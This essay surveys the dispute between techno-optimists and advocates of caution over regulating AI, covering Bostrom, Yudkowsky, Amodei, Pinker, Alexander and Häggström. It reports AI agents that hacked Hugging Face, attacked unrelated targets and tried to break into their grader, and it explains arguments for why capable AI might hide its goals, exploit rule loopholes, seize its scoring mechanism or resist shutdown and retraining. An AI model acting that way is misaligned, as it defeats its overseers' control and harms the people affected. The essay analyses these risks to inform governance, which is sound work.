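# Techno-optimism and caution in governing AI as a remedy for, and a source of, global threats

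## What the dispute is about

People disagree about how to govern artificial intelligence (AI). Some expect it to relieve global threats such as climate change, pandemics, war and disease, while others fear that it will become a global threat itself, perhaps one that causes human extinction. The two groups overlap a good deal, and some of the people who expect the most from AI also fear it the most. These people disagree about how strict the rules should be and how soon governments should impose them.

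An example from biology shows why the rules are hard to write. Suppose a laboratory builds an AI system that predicts which mutations would let a virus escape vaccine immunity. Vaccine designers could use it to prepare for next year's variants, but someone who wanted to start an epidemic could also use it to choose a variant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk* has a similar example, in which an algorithm that finds a cure for superbugs also helps bioterrorists look for viruses that escape such cures. Now suppose a legislature requires a year of safety testing before the laboratory may release its system. The delay probably saves lives if the system helps attackers more than defenders, but if it helps defenders more, people die that year of infections that a better vaccine would have prevented. Researchers use the term offence-defence balance for whether a capability helps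 attackers or defenders more, given their costs and speed. A supporter and an opponent of the testing rule can care equally about these deaths and still disagree because they estimate the balance differently.

### The dangers

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious worldwide harm from which recovery may be possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) classes a world war with conventional weapons as recoverable, while noting that this does not make such a war acceptable. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022) defines existential risk more narrowly, as a risk of human extinction, so a permanent worldwide dictatorship would not count. Its examples of such threats include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change,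 and the use and development of emerging technologies. The last category includes AI, which people also hope will reduce the other threats.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Chess programs already have that kind of lead over every grandmaster, but only at chess. The usual definition, given in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Social skills matter because a system that could outdo people at diplomacy as well as mathematics would be more dangerous than one that could outdo them only at mathematics, but also more useful for preventing wars.

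Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. Developers train an AI system on a measurable target, but meeting the target can fail to achieve their purpose. In the same way, a call centre that pays its staff for each finished call gets shorter calls and leaves callers' problems unsolved, although no manager wanted that. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) connect the worry with older stories of creations that turn on their makers, such as *Frankenstein*, and describe the alignment problem as unsolved, which it still is.

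Background risk, which some papers call state risk, is danger that accumulates each year the world stays as it is, such as disease, nuclear war or natural pandemics. Transition risk, or step risk, is the one-off danger of introducing a new technology, such as superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares choosing between them to deciding whether to have bypass surgery for severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient will probably survive any given day, but the small daily risks add up. Surgery concentrates the danger in a few hours, and if it succeeds the patient gains many years. Delaying surgery may allow the patient to get a better surgeon, but the patient may die before then.

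The same structure appears outside AI. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, gives the example of research on certain biological capabilities, which might raise the danger from biology temporarily but lower it permanently. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) Binder illustrates the model with a background extinction rate of 0.1% a year, which comes to nearly 10% over a century.

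People who agree on every probability can still disagree about how serious the background risk is, because that depends on whom they count. Human extinction in any one year is unlikely, but people now alive are almost certain to die within some decades, and Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day. He therefore separates the person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist, from the impersonal view, which also counts possible future people. Disease and ageing weigh heavily against delay on the person-affecting view, but much less on the impersonal view, because extinction would also prevent all the generations that could have followed.

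### AI as both threat and remedy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist then at the Singularity Institute in California, wrote an early statement of the idea that AI could be one of the gravest dangers and also the remedy for the others. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he could find no major earlier work on AI as a global risk to cite. Oxford University Press published his chapter as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), in a volume that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković.

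Yudkowsky worried most about false confidence. Few people would knowingly press a button that would cause a global catastrophe, so it is more likely that someone will press it believing that it does something else. Researchers are therefore dangerous if they wrongly believe that they can build a safe superintelligence, but knowing that they cannot does not make them dangerous. Yudkowsky also thought that people underestimate both the good and the harm that AI might do, because the word "intelligence" makes them think of the gap between Einstein and an ordinary person, when the gap that matters is the one between humans and other species.

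His case for AI as a remedy was about the order in which technologies arrive. He compared AI with molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, which he also regarded as a possible catastrophe. A safe superintelligence can help people with nanotechnology, but if they build nanotechnology first and survive, they still have to face AI, and he could not see how nanotechnology would make that easier. Other things equal, he wanted AI to come first. This argument depends on the AI being safe, so he counted faster computers as a net harm because they make powerful AI easier to build without making it easier to align.

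He has since moved to the cautious extreme of the debate. In 2025 he and Nate Soares called for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. In the chapter, he had thought that halting a technology altogether tends to require unanimous agreement, which he considered impossible. On Bostrom's reading, he and Soares still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

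Bostrom opposes the ban. He concludes that, under many assumptions, the best course for people now alive is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström attacks this as accelerationism, the view that AI development should go as fast as possible and that rules slowing it do net harm. The label fits Bostrom's advice to move quickly better than his advice to pause.

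### Techno-optimism and precaution

Hope for AI is one case of techno-optimism, the belief that technology does, or will, make the good in the world outweigh the bad. Some versions add that little else is necessary. This definition follows the philosopher John Danaher's *Techno-Optimism* (2022), which opens with the example of Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon. When a journalist asked him about climate change in 2019, Bezos said that "you can invent your way out of any box".

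Danaher's definition of techno-optimism excludes someone who thinks that technology improves life but that the world stays bad overall. Peter Königs, in a discussion note on the paper, distinguishes technology making the world better from technology making it good. A defense of techno-optimism needs four premises: what the facts are or will be, which values to judge them by, that the good outweighs the bad on those values, and that technology plays a key role in this result. An optimist about AI and pandemics would have to show that outbreaks will become rarer or milder, and that much of the improvement is due to AI rather than, say, better clinics and cleaner water.

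The modest form of techno-optimism holds that technology can help. In the weakest version Danaher describes, the good could prevail by a small margin, with technology important but not sufficient. The strong form holds that the good is certain to prevail by a wide margin, and that technology is both necessary and sufficient for this. The investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto leans towards the strong form. *Do All Problems Have Technical Fixes?* (Hill, 2024) discusses a related idea, tech solutionism, which holds that every problem has a workable technical fix.

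Danaher rejects the strong claim. People can use a new device for good or ill (the nuclear bomb is his example), so a society also needs institutions that select among ideas. Markets select for profit, democracies for what majorities prefer, science for what other researchers can replicate, and legal and regulatory institutions for what fits the official rules. None of them selects specifically for ideas that make the good prevail, so he wants people to think carefully about the mix of institutions. A modest techno-optimist therefore relies partly on regulation and can favour strict rules for AI.

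The best-known idea on the cautious side is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protective action against serious harm before the harm is proved. *Precautions & nature* puts the number of definitions at twenty or more. The weak form, familiar from the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong form holds that governments should take protective measures against an uncertain threat. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses the Wingspread Statement of 1998 as the model for the strong form.

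### The charge of under-regulation

Critics of techno-optimism charge that it leads to under-regulation, meaning regulation weaker than a decision-maker would choose if they had accurate beliefs and considered everyone who bears the risk. This is different from having few rules. A country with no AI statute may regulate adequately if its courts already make companies pay for the harm they cause and the remaining dangers are small. A country may also under-regulate despite having hundreds of pages of rules on labels and paperwork, if none of them applies to a system like the virus predictor.

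A government can fall short of this standard without being optimistic, because it may know the facts exactly but consider only its own survival. In Binder's model, an actor that faces more background danger than humanity as a whole will accept more transition risk to escape it. For instance, a government under threat of nuclear war might deploy a superintelligence to protect itself, even if the risk is too high for everyone else. So a weak law is not in itself evidence that optimism produced it.

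Set out step by step, the charge has four links:

1. People expect AI to solve global problems.
2. They therefore want fewer rules for AI.
3. The law becomes weaker as a result.
4. The weaker law is weaker than it should be.

Each link can fail while the others hold. Bezos's remark illustrates the expectation, but he was speaking of invention in general, and his confidence is poor evidence of what voters or legislators expect. High expectations also need not make people want fewer rules. Yudkowsky expected a safe superintelligence to help with nearly every other problem, and he wanted far more care as a result. Hope may also weaken rules on something other than AI. Someone who counts on AI to fix the climate may lose interest in cutting emissions while wanting AI companies regulated as strictly as before. That would be moral hazard, which here means taking less care about a problem because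 one expects a future remedy.

In legislatures, lobbying or rivalry between states can outweigh public opinion, so a worried public may get weak rules and a hopeful one may get strict rules. A law that optimism has weakened might also be better as a result. If the year of testing for the virus predictor would have caused more deaths than it prevented, the legislators were right to drop the rule, whatever their motives. This part of the charge is the hardest to test, because one must estimate how large the risks and benefits are before saying what an informed and impartial decision-maker would choose.

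### Where the positions part

Those estimates differ widely, and the first disagreement is about how much AI can reduce other dangers when it may also help the people who cause them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that AI that can do the work of human researchers will probably compress decades of scientific progress into years or months. The paper's case for optimism about medicine and international cooperation depends on that speed, and so does its case for concern about many risks, including AI takeover. Readers who doubt that progress will be so fast therefore have reason to give both less weight.

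People disagree about how much risk of extinction AI's benefits would justify, if those benefits are real, and whether people not yet born count in the answer. They also disagree about whether waiting makes advanced AI safer or mainly prolongs everyone's exposure to existing dangers. Past experience might guide the choice, but people dispute whether governments have more often regulated new technologies too much or too little. The critics' charge raises two further questions, whether people who are hopeful about AI want fewer rules for it and whether their hopes have affected the law. Surveys and the record of legislation provide direct evidence on both.

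## The optimists' case

AI optimists disagree about regulation. Accelerationists such as Andreessen oppose nearly every rule written specifically for AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to cure most major diseases within about a decade, but he also wants governments to have the power to block unsafe models. Accelerationists and libertarian technology writers make the main arguments for moving fast, though Amodei accepts parts of several of these arguments.

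### Deaths from delay

Andreessen argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) that slowing AI costs lives. The manifesto consists mostly of short statements of belief. He writes that medicine is primitive compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and that AI could prevent deaths from causes as different as car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He calls the deaths that result from slowing AI "a form of murder". He counts the precautionary principle, tech ethics and talk of existential risk among the enemies of progress, and blames precaution for holding back nuclear power.

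The argument assumes that AI would prevent many deaths, that rules would delay this, and that a death from lack of a cure is as bad as a death from a faulty product. Governments tend to neglect deaths from lack of a cure because nobody can identify the victims. Suppose a new drug would save 50,000 lives a year and a regulator spends six extra months checking it. About 25,000 people whom the drug would have saved die, but their families do not know that the delay was responsible. If the regulator approves the drug too early and it kills 500 people, newspapers will print their names. An official who wants to keep her job therefore has a reason to be too cautious, even if she also wants to save lives.

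Rules on AI may also prevent deaths, so these arguments do not yet show that governments should leave AI alone. A rule leads to deaths only if life-saving uses of AI depend on what it forbids or slows down. A law that stops a chatbot from explaining how to grow a dangerous virus probably does not slow a program that searches for antibiotics. Optimists reply that harmful and useful abilities are often hard to separate, as with the virus predictor, and that a regulator cannot know which discoveries a rule will prevent. That is a good reason to include lost cures when estimating a rule's effects, but the rule could still save more lives overall.

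The harm from delay also depends on how much AI would speed up medical progress. The best-known estimate is in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines AI that is more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields and runs as millions of copies, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He predicts that it would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a "compressed 21st century". He reasons that a fairly small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, account for much of the progress in biology. Small groups often make these discoveries, sometimes years after the necessary knowledge became available, so a large supply of talented researchers might make them ten times as often. He expects this to bring treatments for nearly all natural infectious diseases and most cancers, and perhaps to double the human lifespan.

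Amodei does not expect a thousandfold speed-up, because he thinks that intelligence is only one of the things that research needs. He lists five factors that limit what it can do:

- Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, however quickly the AI thinks.
- Some questions need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very capable AI could not predict them far ahead.
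- Laws, habits and people's reluctance to change slow the use of discoveries.
- Physical laws rule some things out altogether.

He thinks AI will find ways around some of these limits over time, for instance by designing experiments that yield more data, but that the limits will never disappear entirely.

These limits matter for the argument about delay. Suppose hospitals can test 100 new drugs a year and existing AI systems already propose 500 promising ones. A law that holds back the next AI model for six months would make little difference to patients, because hospitals already have more drugs than they can test. But if researchers have no promising drug for a disease and only the next model can find one, the same law could delay the cure by the full six months.

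In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe, and that AI will "jam or overload" the system unless governments reform it. He wants drug agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests, or simulated control groups in place of some trial participants. For technologies that AI speeds up, he worries more that regulation will slow progress than that it will miss important risks, but he wants stricter rules for AI itself. So someone can take every death from delay seriously and conclude that governments should loosen the rules on drugs rather than those on AI.

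The evidence for the compressed century is still thin. According to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*, Amodei said after Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 that researchers in drug design and cancer genetics were doing some of their work in a fraction of the time it used to take. He added that "all we have are early results" and that trials would still take time.

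### The danger of doing without AI

The philosopher Max More wrote the Proactionary Principle in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. Under it, governments should count the harms of a restriction, including the opportunities it closes off, and treat natural risks on the same basis as technological ones. Ten thousand deaths from influenza would count as much as ten thousand from a laboratory accident. More complains that people judge a new technology as if nothing would go wrong without it.

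By this reasoning, a ban on AI would leave people exposed to background risk, like Bostrom's heart patient who puts off surgery. The argument is strong if existing dangers are serious, AI would reduce them, and nothing else would do so as soon. Disease fits these conditions better than war does. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, even Amodei, who thinks AI inherently favours health, sees no strong reason to think that it inherently favours peace or democracy.

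Background risk is also a better argument against a permanent ban than against a short delay. At Binder's illustrative extinction rate of 0.1% a year, a one-year delay lowers the total risk of extinction if it reduces the risk from the arrival of superintelligence by more than about 0.1 percentage points. The reduction would have to be larger to justify the delay if one also counted the people who would die of disease in the meantime.

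Optimists answer that a delay seldom ends on schedule and that rival countries may not wait. Amodei makes the second argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also cites the benefits people would lose and his belief that companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

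### Correcting errors in use

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, gave the standard defence of trial and error in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. Society can deal with any problems that appear through lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law. More's principle likewise puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction.

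The argument is mainly that using an AI system reveals faults that an inspection before release can miss. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide on loans, and it wrongly rejects most applicants from one district. Some of them complain, a journalist compares their cases, and the bank corrects the system or loses in court. An official who inspected the system before its release might never have thought to check that district, in which case she would have delayed the loans that the system handled well without finding the fault.

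Amodei used similar reasoning to explain why he did not ask for strict rules earlier. Regulators often lack the information they need, a point he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. In 2023 and 2024 he already thought AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, but nobody knew what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law might have produced a lot of paperwork and missed the worst risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that make companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, so that later rules could draw on better evidence.

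Trial and error works only if people survive the error, notice it and can still correct it. A court can make the bank compensate its applicants, but no company could afford full damages for a pandemic that its product caused. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue or to learn from the mistake. Thierer allows for precaution where the harm is catastrophic and irreversible and the evidence is strong. His disagreement with more cautious writers is therefore largely about whether AI belongs in that category and how much evidence is needed to place it there.

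Optimists can reply that small failures usually come before large ones and give people time to react. An incident in July 2026 partly supports them. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system that was grading them. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but the incident helped persuade Amodei that companies should slow down.

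But Amodei also fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Even that would be survivable, but he expects the possible damage to keep growing, and AI now speeds up progress by helping to build its own successors. People can learn from small failures only if they fix the fault before the next system is powerful enough for it to cause much more harm, and Amodei doubts that they will at the present speed.

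### Pinker on intelligence

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, thinks that most forecasts of AI catastrophe misunderstand intelligence. He argued this in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and again in 2026, after the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligent AI pretends to be safe, cures most diseases, ends poverty and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker (2026) begins *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with this scenario and notes that Alexander puts the chance of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three. Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points", a phrase Hollis Robbins (2026) quotes in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review of the exchange.

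Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. It also needs knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observation and experiment. For example, an AI system that has read all the medical literature may still have to test a new compound to learn whether it damages the liver.

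Pinker also wrote, in an earlier essay, that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Some people's drive to dominate others is a product of human evolution, and he sees no reason for an engineered system to have it just because it is intelligent. According to Robbins, Pinker adds in the November essay that AI depends on people for its chips and electricity, which he regards as protection against an AI catastrophe.

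Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that his own argument needs no special theory of intelligence. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more capable than the one before, and he sees no reason why improvement should stop just short of human ability. He also notes that in 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do that sum, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Alexander adds that mental abilities tend to rise together in people, in animals and across generations of AI models, so it makes sense to call one system more intelligent than another.

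Alexander has the stronger argument in this part of the dispute. Even if intelligence consists of many separate skills, as Pinker argues, AI systems have improved at a great many of them at once. Pinker's point about experiments is harder to dismiss, and it resembles Amodei's list of limiting factors. But if the need for experiments means that AI cannot quickly invent a weapon that kills everyone, it should also slow the search for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. An optimist who relies on Pinker to dismiss the danger therefore has to expect fewer deaths from delaying AI.

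The objection about motives is also incomplete, because an AI system may seize control of something to help with its task, without wanting to dominate anyone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to break into their grading system, and a desire to score well would be enough to explain that.

Pinker's conclusion is milder than Andreessen's. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he calls most doom scenarios preposterous but acknowledges in the subtitle that the dangers of AI are real. Robbins writes that he and Alexander both want regulation, and that Pinker's list of safeguards includes making companies pay for the harm they cause. If Pinker is right, the case for rules aimed specifically at preventing extinction is much weaker, but the ordinary reasons for regulating a dangerous product remain.

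### The rules Amodei asks for

Amodei's hopes have stayed much the same since 2024, but he has asked for steadily stricter rules. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he wrote that he talks so much about risks because they are the only thing standing in the way of a very good future. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), published in January, describes powerful AI as a rite of passage for the species. The dangers he discusses include AI systems escaping control, terrorists using AI to make weapons, and governments or AI companies using it to seize power. He warned against "doomerism", by which he meant treating disaster as inevitable or thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. Some readers more worried than he is objected that sober analysis can lead to a high estimate of the danger. At the time of the essay, he still thought it unrealistic to slow the technology substantially.

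By June he thought disclosure laws were no longer enough. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes to regulate AI somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model that uses more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly. He adds that governments may later need tougher measures if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

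In September he called for slower progress. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too simple to teach researchers much about how advanced AI goes wrong. Current models can teach them more, and he believes an extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like that of employees, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits to the pace, and that the United States seek an agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports.

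*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, turns this into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, the embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. In a video that circulated the same month, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. He promised "an age of miracles" if people "do this right".

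The video drew very different replies. In *Disease relics*, the software developer Manton Reece (2026) calls it the most compelling justification he has seen for Anthropic's approach, but he suspects that too many warnings will make users distrust every AI company. Émile Torres (2026), in *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap*, calls the talk of cures a marketing strategy. Torres thinks Amodei's real aim is to replace human beings with enhanced successors, and quotes a passage from *Machines of Loving Grace* about giving people full control over their weight, appearance and reproduction. The passage does go well beyond curing disease, but it describes changes that people would choose for themselves, which falls short of replacing humanity. Cures would also save lives whatever else Amodei hopes for.

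Other critics point to financial interests. Andreessen's venture capital firm invests in AI companies, and Anthropic sells AI. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse. But he notes that Anthropic is winning that race and was preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, however sincere its leaders may be. Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that some executives ask for regulation because it would protect their companies from smaller competitors.

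Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives two reasons to think the companies' warnings are sincere. Their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and researchers without a stake are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control at 10% or more. Amodei's hopes also seem to predate his financial interest, since he says he began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 to speed up medical research.

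Even a sincere executive can be wrong, and one who will profit from a forecast may check it less carefully. Clinical trials will show whether Amodei is right about medicine, whatever his motives. The public has no comparable way to check in advance whether a company has judged its own model's safety correctly, so Karpf's objection is strongest on safety. Amodei's June proposal partly answers that objection, because outsiders would do the testing and the government could overrule the company.

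## The case for caution

Amodei thinks companies can build powerful AI safely if they take more time and let outsiders check their work. Many people who want stricter rules than he does doubt this, and some think companies have no right to try without much wider agreement. A reader can accept some of their arguments and reject others, and which ones they accept affects which policy makes sense.

### No second attempt

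People cannot learn to avoid extinction by trial and error, so they would have to prevent it without having experienced a failure on that scale. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that testing cannot solve this problem, because researchers can safely experiment only on AI systems too weak to kill everyone. Their safety methods then have to work on the first system that is strong enough, which will have options that no earlier system had. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but usually cannot repair in flight. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

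The argument is weaker if AI improves in small steps, because the first dangerous system will resemble the last harmless one, so tests on the harmless system will reveal more about the dangerous one. But small steps help less if a system behaves well only while it is too weak to gain anything by behaving badly.

Delay also does irreversible harm, because some patients die before a cure arrives, but a society can end a delay that has gone on too long. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers it unlikely that a halt to AI would last for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who does not want the fire put out, in case they can never get warm again. She also calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" beside those of under-regulation. The claim about stakes is plausible on the impersonal view, but much less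 so on the person-affecting view, which gives full weight to everyone who dies during the halt.

### Why a capable system might resist correction

Developers train a modern AI system rather than write its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's answers score well, and developers cannot read those numbers well enough to tell what the system has learned to pursue. Many different aims could produce the same high score. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which favoured people who liked sweet food because sugar supplied energy. Those people's descendants now buy sweeteners that supply almost no energy. An AI system trained to please its users might likewise come to pursue something that only coincided with pleasing them during training.

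Some things are useful for almost any goal, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. A very capable system whose only goal was to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, but few if its developers retrained it for another task, and none if someone switched it off. It would therefore have a reason to prevent shutdown and retraining, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive. If it planned well, it would also hide its goal for as long as people could still stop it.

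Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind current AI, reaches a similar conclusion in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) by considering loopholes. He imagines a system with a main goal and written rules about what it must not do. If the goal is easy to reach without breaking the rules on any reading, there is no problem. If it is hard, the system will look for a reading that satisfies the words but defeats their purpose, as a company's lawyers might, and a superintelligence would be better at this than any lawyer. The system might also seize control of the mechanism that scores it. It would then have to stop people from taking the mechanism back, which gives it another reason to resist shutdown. Bengio adds that someone might simply give an AI system the goal of preserving itself.

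None of this would be very dangerous if people could always win a struggle with AI. Pinker sees AI's need for people to supply chips and electricity as a safeguard. But Bengio had already considered a system that could control robots to do physical work. Such a system would no longer need people and would have a reason to get rid of anyone who might turn it off.

Amodei objects in *The Adolescence of Technology* that neat theories about AI often prove wrong when researchers train real systems. Häggström accepts that there are many complications but replies that Amodei should explain why they would make the outcome better for humanity. The comparison with evolution is also loose, because developers can look for bad behaviour and retrain a system, whereas natural selection has no foresight. These objections count more against Yudkowsky and Soares, who are nearly certain of disaster if anyone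 builds superintelligence with present methods, than against Bengio, who claims only that nobody yet knows how to make such a system behave as intended. Bengio's claim is easier to defend and is enough to justify a good deal of caution.

### Consent

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery, but patients decide for themselves whether to have an operation, while a company that launched a superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone. Häggström argues that nobody may take such a gamble for the rest of humanity without informed consent, a position he developed in a 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He asks for the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population" rather than unanimity, which would amount to a complete prohibition. He also criticizes Bostrom's paper on timing for not mentioning consent.

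He also doubts that many people would accept a small chance of AI killing everyone in return for a thousand-year life. He expects most would think the question absurd, even if the chance were 1%. That is a guess, though a survey could test it.

An optimist can answer that patients who die waiting for a cure did not consent to the delay. Many ethical traditions treat exposing people to a new danger as worse than failing to rescue them from an old one, which favours Häggström, but people who care only about the number of deaths will not accept the distinction. Another problem is that his majority rule is closer to an election than to a patient's consent. If 70% of humanity voted to go ahead, the other 30% would face the danger without having agreed to it. No institution could organise a worldwide vote either, although a treaty that most countries ratified after public debate would come closer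 to one than a decision by one company's board.

Even if AI were very likely to turn out well, it would still matter who had the right to accept the remaining risk. Early in 2026, Häggström worried that Amodei was the kind of leader who might go ahead without asking. Amodei has since called for democratic governments to help set the pace of AI development, which partly addresses that worry.

### Whether narrow tools would be enough

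People would have less reason to accept the dangers of general AI if they could get the cures without it. In June 2026 Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, whom Amodei once mentored, argued for slower AI progress in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic. She has a mutation that greatly raises her risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier. If curing cancer were the only result of more powerful AI systems, she writes, "I would cheer for their arrival." But she thinks their other effects are arriving too quickly for society to handle. According to goargulaainews (2026), a site that summarises AI news, those effects include unemployment, inequality, surveillance and warfare, so her argument would still apply if there were no danger of extinction.

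She also doubts that more intelligence is what cancer research most needs. Cancer researchers must wait for experiments and trials and cannot experiment freely on patients, whereas chess programs can generate unlimited data by playing themselves. Doctors and scientists do not make full use of the tools they already have. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its makers a Nobel Prize but has not yet transformed drug development.

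AlphaFold is also a narrow tool, since it can predict a protein's shape but cannot plan a cyberattack. Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, said in March that the future lies in building more models for "narrow prediction problems" (Fortune, 2026). He reasoned that, unlike language, biology does not follow the same rules throughout. Azmine Toushik Wasi (2026) likewise argues in *Biomedical NLP Demands Specialization, Not Generalization* that large general models are a poor fit for medicine because mistakes there are so dangerous.

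But general models already help. Pierson's students describe an analysis in plain English and let AI write the code, and one of them recently made a medical discovery with AI's help. She also notes that Anthropic, fearing bioweapons, at first stopped its Fable 5 model from answering most basic biology questions, which made it less useful for cancer research than weaker models. The restriction could have had that effect only if general models were of some use to researchers. Amodei's forecast also depends on AI that chooses questions and designs experiments, which AlphaFold cannot do.

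Narrow tools could therefore deliver part of the benefit, probably more in drug design and screening than in basic research. Relying on them would greatly reduce the danger of a system that resists correction, because a protein predictor makes no plans. But it would not prevent misuse, because a terrorist could still use a narrow tool such as the virus predictor.

### Precaution as a decision rule

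Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, made the best-known objection to the strong precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that the principle forbids every option, including precaution. Releasing the virus predictor might lead to deaths, for instance, but so might delaying it, so the principle forbids both. Sunstein thinks the principle appears to be a usable guide only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. They tend to fear a new technology more than a familiar disease, for example.

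He proposes a narrower rule for catastrophes. When regulators cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, and some would be catastrophic, it can make sense to choose the option with the least bad worst case, which decision theorists call maximin. Regulators should still look for the cheapest effective measure and check that it does not create a catastrophic risk of its own.

Maximin is a poor rule for everyday life, because someone who always followed it would never cross a street. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, adapting an idea of John Rawls, set out in 2006 the conditions under which it is reasonable. Consider a camper who has bread in his bag and finds some mushrooms that he cannot identify. He should eat the bread, for these reasons:

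- He has no reliable way to estimate the chance that the mushrooms are poisonous.
- They would improve his supper only a little.
- Dying would be unacceptable.
- Poisonous mushrooms are a realistic danger.

If he were starving, or had an expert with him, the rule would no longer be a safe guide.

AI clearly meets the condition about an unacceptable outcome, but the condition about probabilities is harder to judge. Critics sometimes compare worry about AI to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. Bengio replies that the chance is not tiny, since the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put it at 5%. Critics also say that nobody can calculate the risk, and he replies that policymakers should act on serious arguments even without a reliable number. Both replies are reasonable, but they support different methods. If the 5% is informative, policymakers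 can weigh harms against benefits in the ordinary way and do not need maximin, but the case for maximin is stronger if the figure is little better than a guess.

The condition about small gains is the hardest to meet. A healthy 30-year-old may lose little by waiting two years for advanced AI, but a patient with a fatal disease, like the starving camper, could lose much more. A short delay comes closer to meeting the condition than a permanent ban does, because most people would still receive the benefits later.

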